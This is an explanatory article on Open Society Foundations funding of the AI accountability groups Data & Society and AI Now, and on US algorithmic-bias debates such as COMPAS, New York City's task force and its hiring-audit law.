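# Open Society Foundations funding of US AI accountability research and advocacy groups

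## Open Society Foundations, its grantees and the grant record

Open Society Foundations (OSF) is the network of grantmaking foundations that the financier George Soros founded and endowed. It funds groups in many countries that work on free expression, accountable government, justice and equality. Since at least 2014, its US grantees have included organizations that study the harms of algorithms. These organizations work in AI accountability, the effort to make those who build or use automated systems answer for the systems' effects through disclosure, testing, legal duties or limits on use. Two research institutes that began in New York, Data & Society and the AI Now Institute, are among the best-known US organizations in the field. Both get most of their funding from foundations, but tax returns and donor lists show only part of how much came from OSF.

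Open Society Foundations (2024) reports in a factsheet that its founder, George Soros, has given it more than $32 billion since 1984 and that it has spent $21.0 billion to date. It spent $1.3 billion in 2022, including $302.7 million in the United States. Binaifer Nowrojee succeeded Mark Malloch-Brown as president in April 2024.

Open Society Foundations makes its US grants through legal entities with other names, two of which are relevant here: the Open Society Institute and the Foundation to Promote Open Society. Each files an annual tax return for private foundations, Form 990-PF, that lists every grant with its recipient, purpose and amount. The institute's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* for 2024 reports assets of $5.40 billion and charitable disbursements of $266.8 million, including $146.9 million in grants. The Foundation to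 Promote Open Society held $10.84 billion at the end of 2024 and disbursed $504.0 million that year, down from $775.1 million in 2023, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Foundation To Promote Open Society*. Together the two disbursed about $771 million in 2024, minus any payments between them.

InfluenceWatch, a website of the conservative Capital Research Center that profiles donors and advocacy groups, dates the Foundation to Promote Open Society to 2008 and describes it as Soros's primary grantmaking entity, with nearly $491 million in grants in 2018. The site is hostile to Soros, but its description fits the tax totals on this point. A search of only the Open Society Institute's tax returns can therefore miss most of what OSF gives.

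### The two institutes

The technology scholar danah boyd founded Data & Society in 2014 with a gift from Microsoft, according to InfluenceWatch. The nonprofit research institute studies the social effects of data-heavy technologies and automation, with work on artificial intelligence, labor, health and online disinformation.

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017. The institute describes its work as "diagnosis and policy research" and has a narrower set of targets than Data & Society: commercial surveillance, the concentration of power in a few companies and the lack of public accountability. It has operated independently since mid-2022 and is now a charity in its own right, with Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West as co-executive directors.

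That change of status makes AI Now's grants harder to find. While the institute was part of NYU, foundations supported it through grants to the university. At another time the money went to Aspiration, a San Francisco charity that acted as fiscal sponsor, which means it received and managed grants for projects without their own charitable status. A grant list may therefore record money for AI Now under NYU or Aspiration and mention the institute only in the statement of purpose, if at all.

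### What OSF gave

The best evidence for OSF's support of Data & Society is the recipient's own list of funders by year, which includes OSF under 2014, 2015, 2016, 2017 (twice), 2019, 2021, 2022 and 2024. Several entries give multi-year terms: 2016 to 2018, 2017 to 2019 (for one of the two 2017 entries), 2019 to 2021, 2022 to 2024 and 2024 to 2025. If each entry stands for one grant, OSF made nine grants in eleven years. Together the entries cover every calendar year from 2014 through 2025, because earlier multi-year terms include 2018, 2020 and 2023, the years with no OSF entry.

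The list is good evidence that the grants on it existed but weaker evidence that there were no others, because it omits at least one. The Hewlett Foundation's *Data & Society* grant page for May 2021 records $200,000 for the institute's work on media manipulation, yet the list has no Hewlett entry for Data & Society under 2021. It could also be missing an OSF grant.

The list gives no amounts or purposes, and neither does the most obvious tax return, that of the Open Society Institute. Form 990-PF grant lists of this kind are sorted by the recipient's city, so a grant to Data & Society should appear under New York. The Open Society Institute reported no grant to Data & Society among its New York recipients in 2021, although Data & Society names OSF as a funder for that year. The Foundation to Promote Open Society most likely paid the grant, but the payment may instead have been made in a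 different tax year from the award. The amount OSF gave Data & Society is not established for any year, nor is the split between general and project funding.

The evidence that OSF funded AI Now is even thinner. No date or amount for a grant has been established, so OSF's place among the institute's funders remains unconfirmed. In 2021 the Open Society Institute gave NYU $626,000 for the technology program at its Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, which is separate from AI Now. It also gave Aspiration $1,000,000 that year, but the purpose line designates that grant for Reset, another sponsored project, "to advance a resilient digital public sphere". Matching grants by recipient name alone could therefore wrongly credit AI Now with $1.6 million.

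The same 2021 return does list three grants for related work. The NYU human rights center's grant was for research on how "datafication and digital states" affect human rights, a subject close to that of the two institutes. Community Partners, a Los Angeles fiscal sponsor, received $150,000 for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a team of statisticians, to strengthen statistical science for human rights accountability. Yale University received $125,000 for its law school's Information Society Project, to protect the rights of internet users. The three grants total $901,000, about 0.3 percent of the $310.7 million that the Open Society Institute paid out in grants that year. Only the NYU grant's purpose clearly concerns automated government. The other two went to organizations in the field for aims broader than AI.

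### OSF beside the other funders

Data & Society lists the Ford Foundation and the MacArthur Foundation as funders under nine each of the years from 2014 to 2024, and OSF under eight. It lists Luminate, a foundation that grew out of the philanthropy of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, under 2014, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and the related Omidyar Network under 2022 and 2024. The list does not give amounts for any of these funders. It includes sixteen funders for 2024.

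Some of the other funders publish individual awards, which give a sense of scale. The Ford Foundation's grants to AI Now also show how the terms of support can loosen over time. The first, *For the AI Now Institute to establish a Civil Rights Program Associate*, paid for a new post to guide research on civil rights. The next, *Core support for AI Now Institute's Policy Research Program*, covered a whole program. By 2025, Ford was funding the institute directly with *General support for research on diagnosing the harms of unaccountable and concentrated power in the tech industry*.

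Published records show awards to Data & Society from Hewlett, the MacArthur Foundation, and the Internet Society Foundation, which supports research on an open internet. MacArthur also awarded Data & Society general operating support.

| Funder | Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose and term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation | NYU, for AI Now | October 2017 | $250,000 | Civil rights post, to August 2020 |
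| Ford Foundation | NYU, for AI Now | August 2019 | $250,000 | Policy research program, to August 2021 |
| Hewlett Foundation | Data & Society | May 2021 | $200,000 | Media manipulation program, 14 months |
| Internet Society Foundation | Data & Society | December 2021 | $200,000 | Research grant, to May 2023 |
| Hewlett Foundation | Data & Society | June 2022 | $200,000 | General operating support, 12 months |
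| MacArthur Foundation | Data & Society | 2023 | $40,000 | One-year award |
| Hewlett Foundation | Data & Society | July 2023 | $600,000 | General operating support, 36 months |
| Ford Foundation | AI Now | November 2025 | $367,500 | General support, to October 2026 |

Published grant figures can mislead. Ford Foundation lists a total of $0 for *General support to advance public understanding of the social implications* of data-centric technologies, a grant to Data & Society that runs from June 2025 to May 2026. Ford presumably booked the money under another approval, since a foundation is unlikely to announce a grant that provides no money.

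OSF's possible share of Data & Society's budget is hard to judge because the institute's revenue varies widely from year to year. Cause IQ's *Program areas at Data & Society Research Institute* lists revenue of $5,887,346 in the latest reported year and $3,287,575 in the year before. Grantable, another aggregator of nonprofit tax data, assigns the larger figure to 2024, along with total assets of $10.3 million. Revenue in 2020 was about $6.5 million. Such swings are common at nonprofits that rely on multi-year grants, because accounting rules often count the whole award in the year the donor commits it. The $5.9 million received in one good year is therefore a poor guide to what the institute can spend every year.

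Hewlett's latest award averages $200,000 a year. If OSF gave at that rate, its money made up about 3 percent of Data & Society's revenue in 2024 and 6 percent the year before. To supply a tenth of the 2024 revenue, OSF would have had to give about $590,000 that year. It has made grants of that size to others, including $626,000 for the NYU human rights center, so a tenth is possible. A dominant share seems unlikely, given the sixteen named funders. OSF could have had a larger role at the start, when Data & Society was new and a single grant could have paid for much of its staff, but the early entries don't list amounts either.

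The grants are small relative to OSF's overall spending. In 2024, Data & Society's entire revenue was less than 1 percent of what OSF's two main US entities disbursed.

### General support and the independence dispute

The purpose of a grant matters as much as its size. A project grant pays for a stated piece of work, so the funder has a say in the subject before the research begins. Ford's 2017 grant to NYU, for example, created a job with a set topic. The Sloan Foundation similarly supported a three-year study by Crawford, Whittaker and the NYU law professor Jason Schultz of the datasets that developers use to train and test AI systems. An OSF entity can go further and fund work whose stated purpose already assumes a conclusion. In 2024, the Open Society Institute gave one individual $31,438 to educate the public and "dismantle data-driven policing programs" that it blamed for worsening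 homelessness in Los Angeles.

The recipient of a general support grant may spend it on salaries, rent or any study it likes, so the funder cannot steer a particular paper by withholding that paper's budget. The funder still decides whether to give the group money, how much, for how long and whether to renew the grant. An institute that returns to the same foundation every two or three years has reason to keep that foundation content, even if nobody there ever comments on a draft. Most of OSF's dated grants to Data & Society have terms of that length. It is unknown whether these grants were general support, so they may not have given the institute the freedom that Hewlett's later grants did.

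The distinction also affects political work. US tax rules penalize a private foundation that earmarks a grant for lobbying, but a public charity may use general support for its own lobbying within legal limits. In its 2021 and 2024 returns, the Open Society Institute answered "No" when asked whether it had attempted to influence legislation. That answer covers the foundation's own conduct, not what its grantees did with unrestricted money.

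Data & Society says in *Our Supporters* that it takes no funding that would affect its ability to work "free of external interference", and that it protects the independence of its researchers and fellows. The AI Now Institute goes further, saying that it takes no money from corporate donors, including the technology companies it studies. It describes its foundation funding as generally not earmarked for specific projects, and says funders do not dictate its areas of research or influence its findings. The earlier Ford and Sloan grants, from AI Now's years at NYU, are consistent with its current policy, but they show that foundations once gave its researchers money for specific topics.

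The two institutes treat corporate money differently. Data & Society began with Microsoft's gift and still listed Microsoft as a funder in 2017. AI Now refuses corporate money, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest for a group that writes about the power of technology companies. But this leaves it dependent on a fairly small number of foundations with similar views, and a few of them can matter a great deal. Besides Ford's $367,500, AI Now has received $500,000 from the joint initiative described in Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

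Critics emphasize the donors' politics. InfluenceWatch calls Data & Society a left-of-center group that promotes censorship of online speech, and points to Ford and OSF as left-leaning backers. The list of donors is not enough to support that charge, because foundations looking for researchers who already shared their concerns would produce the same list. A better objection is that a foundation can shape a field without interfering in anyone's work, by picking from many applicants the few whose questions it likes. Researchers with other questions find no salary and go elsewhere. The statements of independence do not meet this objection, because they concern how a group behaves after it has the money.

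There is some reason to take the objection seriously in OSF's case. OSF issued a call for proposals on the subject in 2015, and Janet Haven moved from OSF to Data & Society, which she later led. The usual reply, that a group with many donors answers to none of them, is only partly convincing because donors sometimes act together. OSF and several of the same foundations joined in a 2023 pledge. Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* puts the funders' collective investment in the field at $200 million and lists their common priorities for it. Having many donors protects a group less from donor influence when the donors share priorities, as these sixteen do.

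But Data & Society's list of funders also includes the National Science Foundation, health and education funders, and Microsoft, whose interests plainly differ from OSF's. A researcher there who lost one donor's favor could turn to others. The selection argument is therefore most plausible for the field as a whole, where the foundations' shared preferences help determine which kinds of group exist, and much weaker as an account of any one report. To show that OSF had influenced Data & Society's agenda, a critic would need the grant agreements, or evidence that the group changed its research subjects after receiving OSF's money and that the change had no other likely cause.

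## From 2014 to 2018, bias and public oversight of algorithms

Data & Society took up the accountability of algorithms in 2014, the year it was founded. *Primer*, a workshop paper from that March (Kneese, Rosenblat and boyd, 2014), treated accountability as a system of checks on power, in which political, economic and social pressure restrains governments and companies, with help from journalists and advocates. The paper said it was unclear how these checks could work on decisions that software makes from data.

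### A human rights funder turns to algorithms

OSF came to the subject through human rights. In February 2015 it joined the Ford Foundation and the Media Democracy Fund, a US grantmaker for digital rights, in a call for proposals titled "Quantified Society: Examining the Consequences of Algorithmic Decision Making for Open Societies". The funders wanted applicants from Europe and the Global South, according to *Opportunity* (2015), a notice from ESCR-Net, a network of human rights groups. The call was therefore not aimed at US groups, but it shows why OSF thought algorithms mattered.

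Janet Haven, then an associate director of OSF's Information Program, gave OSF's reasons in *Preserving Open Society in a World Run by Algorithms*. Haven argued that algorithms had begun to shape the news people see, police work, the distribution of public services and the protection of vulnerable people from discrimination. All of these are ordinary concerns for a human rights funder. Many of the harms also fell outside data protection law and the reach of regulators, and researchers had only begun to document them.

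The funders gave $270,000 to 12 projects in 10 countries, an average of $22,500 each. The Panoptykon Foundation in Poland planned to study how an algorithm sorted the country's 1.8 million unemployed people into categories and allotted help to them. Fundación Vía Libre in Argentina chose to study the system that places children in Buenos Aires public schools, and Privacy International chose the data that the City of London's public Wi-Fi collects. *ADC and Derechos Digitales selected as Quantified Society grant winners* (Singh, 2015) names two further recipients, in Argentina and Chile. Grants of this size paid for exploratory studies, and Haven described the projects as only a window onto a much larger field.

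Haven soon moved to Data & Society, one of OSF's US grantees. Haven had joined the Information Program in 2002, according to an interview with ACM, the professional society for computing, and left in January 2016. *Welcoming Janet Haven* (Data & Society, 2016) announced that Haven would start in February as the grantee's first director of programs, and mentioned OSF's work on the "Quantified Society" as a shared interest. Data & Society (2017) named Haven executive director in September 2017.

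Haven's move shows that OSF and Data & Society drew on the same small circle of people. It also put someone with long experience of OSF's thinking in charge of a group that sought OSF's money, which may have helped with later applications. But Data & Society had published on algorithmic accountability almost two years before Haven arrived, and it lists OSF as a funder for 2014 and 2015, so the move cannot have led to its work on the subject or to the first grants. The dates give no indication that OSF arranged the appointment or directed Haven's work afterwards.

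### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known US case of algorithmic bias came from the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, which in May 2016 published an analysis of COMPAS, a risk score that courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The company Northpointe, later renamed equivant, built COMPAS using data such as how many of a defendant's friends had been arrested, and kept the formula secret. OSF is not known to have had any part in ProPublica's analysis.

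ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had a new arrest within two years. About 60 percent of those labeled higher-risk did, and the share was roughly the same for Black and white defendants. But the error rates differed by race. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had labeled 44.85 percent of Black defendants and 23.45 percent of white defendants higher-risk (the false positive rate), according to figures that the blog Grok in Fullness (2016) took from the analysis. Among people who did have a new arrest, it had labeled 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants lower-risk.

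These rates and the share of each group labeled higher risk (58.8 percent of Black defendants and 34.8 percent of white defendants) are enough to reconstruct the whole pattern.

| Of every 1,000 defendants | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 514 | 394 |
| New arrest, after a higher-risk label | 370 | 206 |
| No new arrest | 486 | 606 |
| No new arrest, despite a higher-risk label | 218 | 142 |
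| False positive rate | 45% (218 of 486) | 23% (142 of 606) |
| Higher-risk labels that proved correct | 63% (370 of 588) | 59% (206 of 348) |

Northpointe defended the score with the figures in the last row. If a higher-risk label means about the same chance of a new arrest whatever the defendant's race, a judge can read it the same way for everyone. In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company objected that the newsroom's statistics ignored the different base rates, meaning the share of each group with a new arrest. In a paper published by the Crime and Justice Institute, three researchers also found no predictive bias by race in the same data.

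Both sides had their arithmetic right. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *c* the share of its higher-risk labels that prove correct, and *t* the share of its future arrests that the score catches. Then

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*) / *c* × *t*.

If *c* and *t* are the same for both groups, only the first factor differs. It is 514/486, or about 1.06, for Black defendants and 394/606, or 0.65, for white defendants. The difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who were later arrested. A developer could equalize both *c* and the false positive rates, but only by flagging a much smaller share of future arrestees among Black defendants than among white ones. No score can have equal values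 of *c*, equal false positive rates and equal rates of missed arrests unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building ProPublica's dataset had raised the overall two-year rate of repeat offending from 36.2 percent to 45.1 percent. The base rates in the table are therefore too high. Correcting the mistake barely changed the false positive rates, so the racial gap that ProPublica reported remains.

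A deeper objection is that the base rates count arrests, not crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score can predict arrests equally well for both groups and still bring police bias into court. Neither Northpointe's defense nor the algebra addresses this objection. A court has to decide which mistakes matter most, and nobody had required Northpointe or the courts to make that decision in public.

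### Two proposals of April 2018

Data & Society's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2018) treated that gap as the main lesson of COMPAS. Caplan, Donovan and colleagues had first prepared this short primer for a briefing of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of left-leaning members of Congress. They defined algorithmic accountability as assigning responsibility for how people create an algorithm and for its effects on society, with redress if it does harm. COMPAS met neither requirement. Without a public standard of fairness, Northpointe could choose its own, and no one had the authority to hold the company or the courts to a different one.

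The primer explains the problem better than it explains the solution. Data & Society noted that financial auditors had tested for discrimination since the 1970s, but that no comparable standards existed for the social effects of algorithms. Journalists had filled part of the gap by feeding inputs into closed systems and studying the outputs. Data & Society wanted enforceable rules, starting with audits before and after a product reaches the market, but conceded that full transparency can help people game a system. It did not say who should carry out the audits or which definition of fairness an auditor should apply.

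AI Now published a more detailed procedure the same month. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, took the environmental impact statement as one of their models. US federal agencies write these statements to assess how a proposed action would affect the environment. The AI Now version applied only to public agencies and was meant to begin before an agency acquired a system, even as a gift. Palantir, a data analysis company, had given its software to the New Orleans police free of charge, which made it less visible to the city council. The procedure has six steps:

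1. The agency publishes its own definition of an "automated decision system" and discloses every such system it uses or plans to use, with its purpose, reach, timetable and any rules for its use.
2. The agency assesses each system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, and explains how it will deal with the problems.
3. The agency publishes a plan to give outside researchers access soon after the system goes into use, for instance within six months. Researchers would often need inputs, outputs and past decisions, but not the source code, and would publish their findings.
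4. The public comments on the definition, the disclosures, the assessment and the access plan.
5. People can challenge the agency before an oversight body or a court if it has concealed a system, assessed it badly or let a vendor block access. A successful challenge could stop the agency from using the system.
6. The agency renews the assessment on a regular schedule, such as every two years.

The framework would require vendors to waive trade secrecy for information about testing and unequal effects, and an agency could take a refusal as a warning before it signed a contract. Reisman and colleagues noted that outside review could become an unpaid burden on researchers, while in-house auditors might side with the agencies they were checking. They suggested public money for outside auditors or an independent oversight office.

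The process is weakest at its second step, in which an agency judges a system it already wants. The environmental assessments it is modeled on have the same flaw. One in Corpus Christi, Texas, did not predict that a highway would further segregate a historically Black neighborhood, and residents later won a multimillion-dollar settlement. AI Now's paper relied on public comment and legal challenge to catch such failures, so the process depends on its fifth step. Applied to COMPAS, it would have forced officials to disclose and defend the score's error rates, but it would not have settled which kind of fairness to choose. Canada later required its agencies to complete a checklist version of such assessments, as *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* notes, though this does not prove that AI Now's paper was the cause.

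### New York City's task force

New York City had begun its own attempt at oversight before either paper appeared. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson 2019) traces the process from its critics' side. It is a "shadow report", an outside groups' account of an official process, and its editor, Rashida Richardson of AI Now, had taken part in the campaign it describes.

In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the New York City Council's technology committee, introduced a bill to make agencies publish the source code of algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. City officials replied that the bill might be unworkable, weaken the security of city systems and help people game them. A later draft required a public list of systems and their purposes instead of source code. In December the council dropped every disclosure requirement and voted 47 to 0 for a task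 force that would make recommendations. The bill became Local Law 49 in January 2018 without Mayor Bill de Blasio's signature.

The task force had 18 months to propose, among other things, how people could get an explanation of an automated decision and how the city should test for unequal effects. Its advice was not binding, and the law gave it no power to demand information from agencies. A coalition of advocates and researchers had suggested members to the mayor, and he appointed several of them, including Meredith Whittaker of AI Now, who co-wrote the impact assessment framework. AI Now's framework came out three months after the law, so it cannot have inspired the law.

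Access to information became the main dispute. At a council hearing in April 2019, the chairs said the task force had not agreed on what counted as an automated decision system and had not examined any that the city used. The city did not plan to give them a list. Two task force members, Stoyanovich and Barocas (2019), testified at the same hearing (*Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*), as did Haven and Richardson for their institutes. A week later AI Now published its own chart of known city systems, compiled from news stories and public documents. In comments to the task force, the AI Now Institute (2019) pressed for concrete recommendations and cited an Idaho law that bars vendors of pretrial risk tools from claiming trade secrecy.

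According to the city's official report of November 2019 (New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force, 2019), the law's definition was so broad that it could cover an internet search or a sum in a spreadsheet. Some members wanted to keep it broad so that it would cover every harmful system, while others feared that trivial cases would overwhelm agencies. Officials also had to protect personal data, security and vendors' proprietary information. After a legal review, the members did examine four systems, one each from the transportation, police, education and fire departments. All 20 members and chairs were volunteers, and they published only what they could agree on.

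These difficulties are real, including the problem of definition. Reisman and colleagues had warned that a definition could be broad enough to include a spell-checker or narrow enough to miss the assignment of children to schools. They proposed that each agency write a definition for its own work and defend it in public, but the task force spent months looking for one that would fit the whole city. Even an incomplete list of systems in use would have given the members real cases to test their drafts on. The official report confirms the critics' main complaint, since four systems are a small sample for a city that uses algorithms for tasks as different as child safety assessments and the classification of jail inmates, both examples from PoliticsNY's *Governing by Algorithms* (2019).

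The members recommended a central office to guide agencies, a ranking of systems by priority, public education, and an internal process to check for unequal effects. Agencies would report on their highest-priority systems where law and security allowed. Some members had wanted the office to have enforcement powers, but the group did not reach consensus on this. *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019), by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group in the coalition, dismissed the result as broad ideas that needed no task force. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* (2019) reported that the city defended itself against public criticism from one member.

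AI Now released the shadow report two weeks after the official one, but its contributors had written it in advance, so it contains no formal review of the city's recommendations. Richardson and the other contributors made much more specific demands than the city did. They wanted agencies to keep a public archive of their systems, including those they had exempted from the rules, and to explain a decision within 20 days, or within five business days for urgent matters such as public benefits. To check for unequal effects, they suggested a version of the four-fifths test. In the form US employment regulators commonly use, a system fails if one group gets a favorable result at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most favored group. COMPAS would have failed in Broward County, where 41 percent of Black defendants received a lower-risk label, compared with 65 percent of white defendants.

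The city adopted a small part of this program. When the official report came out, de Blasio created the post of algorithms management and policy officer, according to StateScoop's *New York City releases algorithm task force report* (2019). A week later Peter Koo, a council member, introduced a bill requiring the city to report every year on the automated decision systems its agencies used. The bill would have restored some of the disclosure that the council had given up in 2017.

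## From 2019 to 2022, surveillance, labor and a route into federal policy

During New York City's debate over which algorithms to disclose, researchers at AI Now and Data & Society turned to harms that disclosure alone would not fix. They studied police records, facial recognition and software that manages workers. By the end of 2021, three AI Now researchers were advising a federal regulator.

### Police records and prediction

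Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019), in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, examined what happens when police departments feed records of unlawful policing into predictive policing systems. All three worked at AI Now, and Crawford was also a principal researcher at Microsoft Research. The systems forecast where crimes will occur or who will be involved in them, mainly from past police records. Some of those records are what the paper calls "dirty data", such as records of arrests based on planted evidence or of serious crimes that officers downgraded to improve the figures.

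The authors looked for jurisdictions where a police department had developed or used a predictive system during a period of misconduct documented by government investigations, federal court rulings or court-monitored settlements. They identified 13, including Chicago, New Orleans, New York and Maricopa County in Arizona. They then searched public documents to learn whether records from the period of misconduct had been available to the system. The records had been available in nine jurisdictions, and the evidence was inconclusive in the other four.

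The systems did not necessarily use the data that was available to them. Police departments and vendors disclosed so little that the researchers could seldom trace a record from an unlawful stop to a prediction. Nine out of 13 is also not a national estimate, because the researchers chose places with known misconduct.

The evidence was strongest in Chicago, though it fell short of proof. From 2012 the city's police used versions of the Strategic Subject List, which scored people's risk of shooting someone or being shot. The inputs included a person's age at the latest arrest, supposed gang membership, and the number of arrests for drugs, weapons and violence, even those that didn't lead to a conviction. In the same years, the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois found that many of the department's street stops were unlawful and fell disproportionately on Black residents. When the data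 became public in 2017, the list included 398,684 people, among them 56 percent of the city's Black men under 30. The RAND Corporation evaluated an early version and found that it had not reduced gun violence. However, people on the list were 50 percent more likely than similar people not on it to have a record of a police stop in the following year.

Even in Chicago, Richardson and colleagues did not show how much unlawful arrests had raised anyone's score. To measure that, someone would have to remove the suspect records and rerun the model, which an outsider could not easily do.

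Vendors thought they could leave out the worst records. PredPol, which predicted where crimes would occur, used only each crime's type, place and time, and excluded drug offenses and traffic citations. Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist who co-founded PredPol, argued that researchers should find and correct the bias in police data instead of rejecting it. But officers also decide whether an incident is a crime and how serious it is. Los Angeles police misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offenses between 2005 and 2012, although there is no evidence that PredPol's system used those records.

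Such errors can reinforce themselves. If police patrol one of two equally dangerous neighborhoods more heavily, they record more crime there, so the software forecasts more crime there, which sends patrols back. Brantingham's correction would need an independent measure of actual crime in each neighborhood, which is hard to find. The Justice Department estimates that victims report fewer than half of violent crimes.

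Los Angeles dropped some of its police data programs in 2019. AI Now Institute's *LAPD to scrap some crime data programs after criticism*, an excerpt from a press report, mentions the "dirty data" study and quotes Richardson. The report also refers to findings by Mark Smith, the police department's inspector general. A local review of the programs is a more likely reason for the decision than a study of other cities.

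### The case for halting facial recognition

In its 2019 annual report, AI Now urged governments and businesses to stop using facial recognition in sensitive social and political settings until researchers had studied the risks and adequate rules were in place. In January 2020 the institute published an article by Tranae' Moran about the tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn, who had won a halt to facial recognition in their building and now wanted a moratorium on all residential use.

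The most familiar argument for a halt is that the systems make errors. False matches have led to wrongful arrests, and people have been unable to enter their own apartment buildings because a system failed to recognize them. But developers can reduce such errors, so errors alone make a better case for testing than for a halt. *Assembling Accountability*, a Data & Society report (Moss, Watkins et al., 2021), supplied the stronger argument that an algorithm can do harm while working exactly as its designers intended. A system that correctly identifies every face at a protest may frighten people away from the next one, and greater accuracy makes this worse.

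No accuracy test can detect that harm. The weakness of AI Now's proposal was that it did not define how much study or regulation would be enough to end the temporary halt, so opponents could fairly suspect that it would become a permanent ban.

### Software as a manager

Employers use the same tools on their workers. In two short guides from 2019, Alexandra Mateescu and Aiha Nguyen of Data & Society described workplace monitoring and "algorithmic management", in which a company collects data on its workers and uses it to automate some or all of a manager's decisions.

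Uber was the best-documented case, largely because Alex Rosenblat, also of Data & Society, had studied its drivers with Luke Stark in 2016. At that time the app gave drivers a few seconds to accept a trip, usually without showing the destination, so they could not tell whether the fare would justify the drive to the passenger. Uber tracked how many offers each driver accepted and canceled. It raised fares in busy areas to attract drivers, but the higher rate could disappear before they arrived. Passengers rated drivers out of five after each trip, and a driver whose average fell too low could lose access to the app.

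Uber could thus control pay, pace and discipline without a supervisor giving orders, while classifying the drivers as independent contractors. Rosenblat and Stark relied on interviews and drivers' online forums, which are good sources on how drivers experienced the system and how it worked from their side, but cannot establish how often drivers lost money or access. Facial recognition later became another way for drivers to lose access. Data & Society cited a 2018 report of transgender drivers locked out of their Uber accounts.

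A bias audit would miss most of this, because an app could treat men and women, or Black and white drivers, identically and still impose an exhausting pace or unpredictable pay on all of them.

### Why a completed assessment may not reduce harm

*Assembling Accountability* was mainly about algorithmic impact assessments, which AI Now had proposed for public agencies in 2018. Moss and colleagues compared impact assessments in finance, the environment, human rights and privacy, and identified ten components common to them. These determine who can demand an assessment, when it happens, who carries it out, what it measures, what the public sees and what follows if a system does harm. Several jurisdictions had already adopted algorithmic impact assessments, but according to the report none had dealt adequately with all ten.

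The argument depends on the difference between a harm and an impact, which is something an institution chooses to measure as a stand-in for harm. For hiring software, the impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, while the harm is that a qualified woman does not get the job. A company can measure the error rates correctly, publish them and complete every required step without changing who gets hired. It can also choose a measure that misses the harm, especially if it doesn't consult the people who would have pointed it out.

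The report is more useful for finding faults in a law than for writing one. It does not recommend a particular arrangement of the ten components, on the grounds that systems, governing bodies and affected communities vary too much for a single model. Instead, it calls for a broad range of participants to work out the arrangement by consensus. Legislators still have to name the assessors and set the dates and penalties, and a vendor may never agree with the people its product rejects.

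OSF was among Data & Society's funders in 2021, but nothing ties its money to this report.

### New York City's audit law for hiring tools

New York City enacted a version of the audit remedy for hiring software in late 2021, as Local Law 144. Employers were already using such software to rank applicants and score interviews. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an interview app's questions only in German and received 6 out of 9 for competence in English. Laurie Cumbo, a council member, sponsored the bill in early 2020, and the law took effect in July 2023 after two delays.

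The law covers "automated employment decision tools" in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare selection rates between groups, as the four-fifths test does. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.70. That is below the test's threshold of 0.8, but the employer meets its duty under Local Law 144 by publishing the figure.

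The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, wrote the detailed rules. Data & Society commented on a draft in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* and called the law one of the first anywhere to require an independent bias audit of an algorithm. The final rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties. According to SHRM, the association of human resources professionals, the scope was narrowed late in the drafting.

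The ten components from *Assembling Accountability* make the law's gaps easy to see.

| Component | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | A city law |
| Actors and forum | Employers answer to the city agency, but software vendors do not |
| Catalyzing event | Use of a tool that the employer considers covered |
| Time frame | Every year |
| Public access | A summary on each employer's website, with no central register |
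| Public consultation | On the city's rules, but not on individual tools |
| Method | Selection or scoring rates and impact ratios |
| Assessors | Independent auditors whom the employer hires |
| Impacts | Differences by sex, race and ethnicity |
| Harms and redress | Fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, no limit on disparities and no right for applicants to sue under the law |

Researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports tested the law in its first months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might.

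| Employers | Checked | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The researchers did not conclude that the rest, about 95 percent, were breaking the law, because an employer with no audit may use no such tool or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, and outsiders cannot check which. They called this situation "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using its tools for New York jobs to comply, a rare documented case of the law changing an employer's conduct.

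The sample was also limited mostly to employers that recruit Cornell students, and because the students did not submit applications, they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers with the worst results have the strongest reason to hide them, because one continuing violation would cost at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.70 could help a rejected applicant bring a more expensive discrimination case.

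More audits have appeared since, and Gerchick (2025) analyzed the 44 public reports known by early November 2024. That is still a small number for a city of New York's size, but it doesn't show how many employers should have published one.

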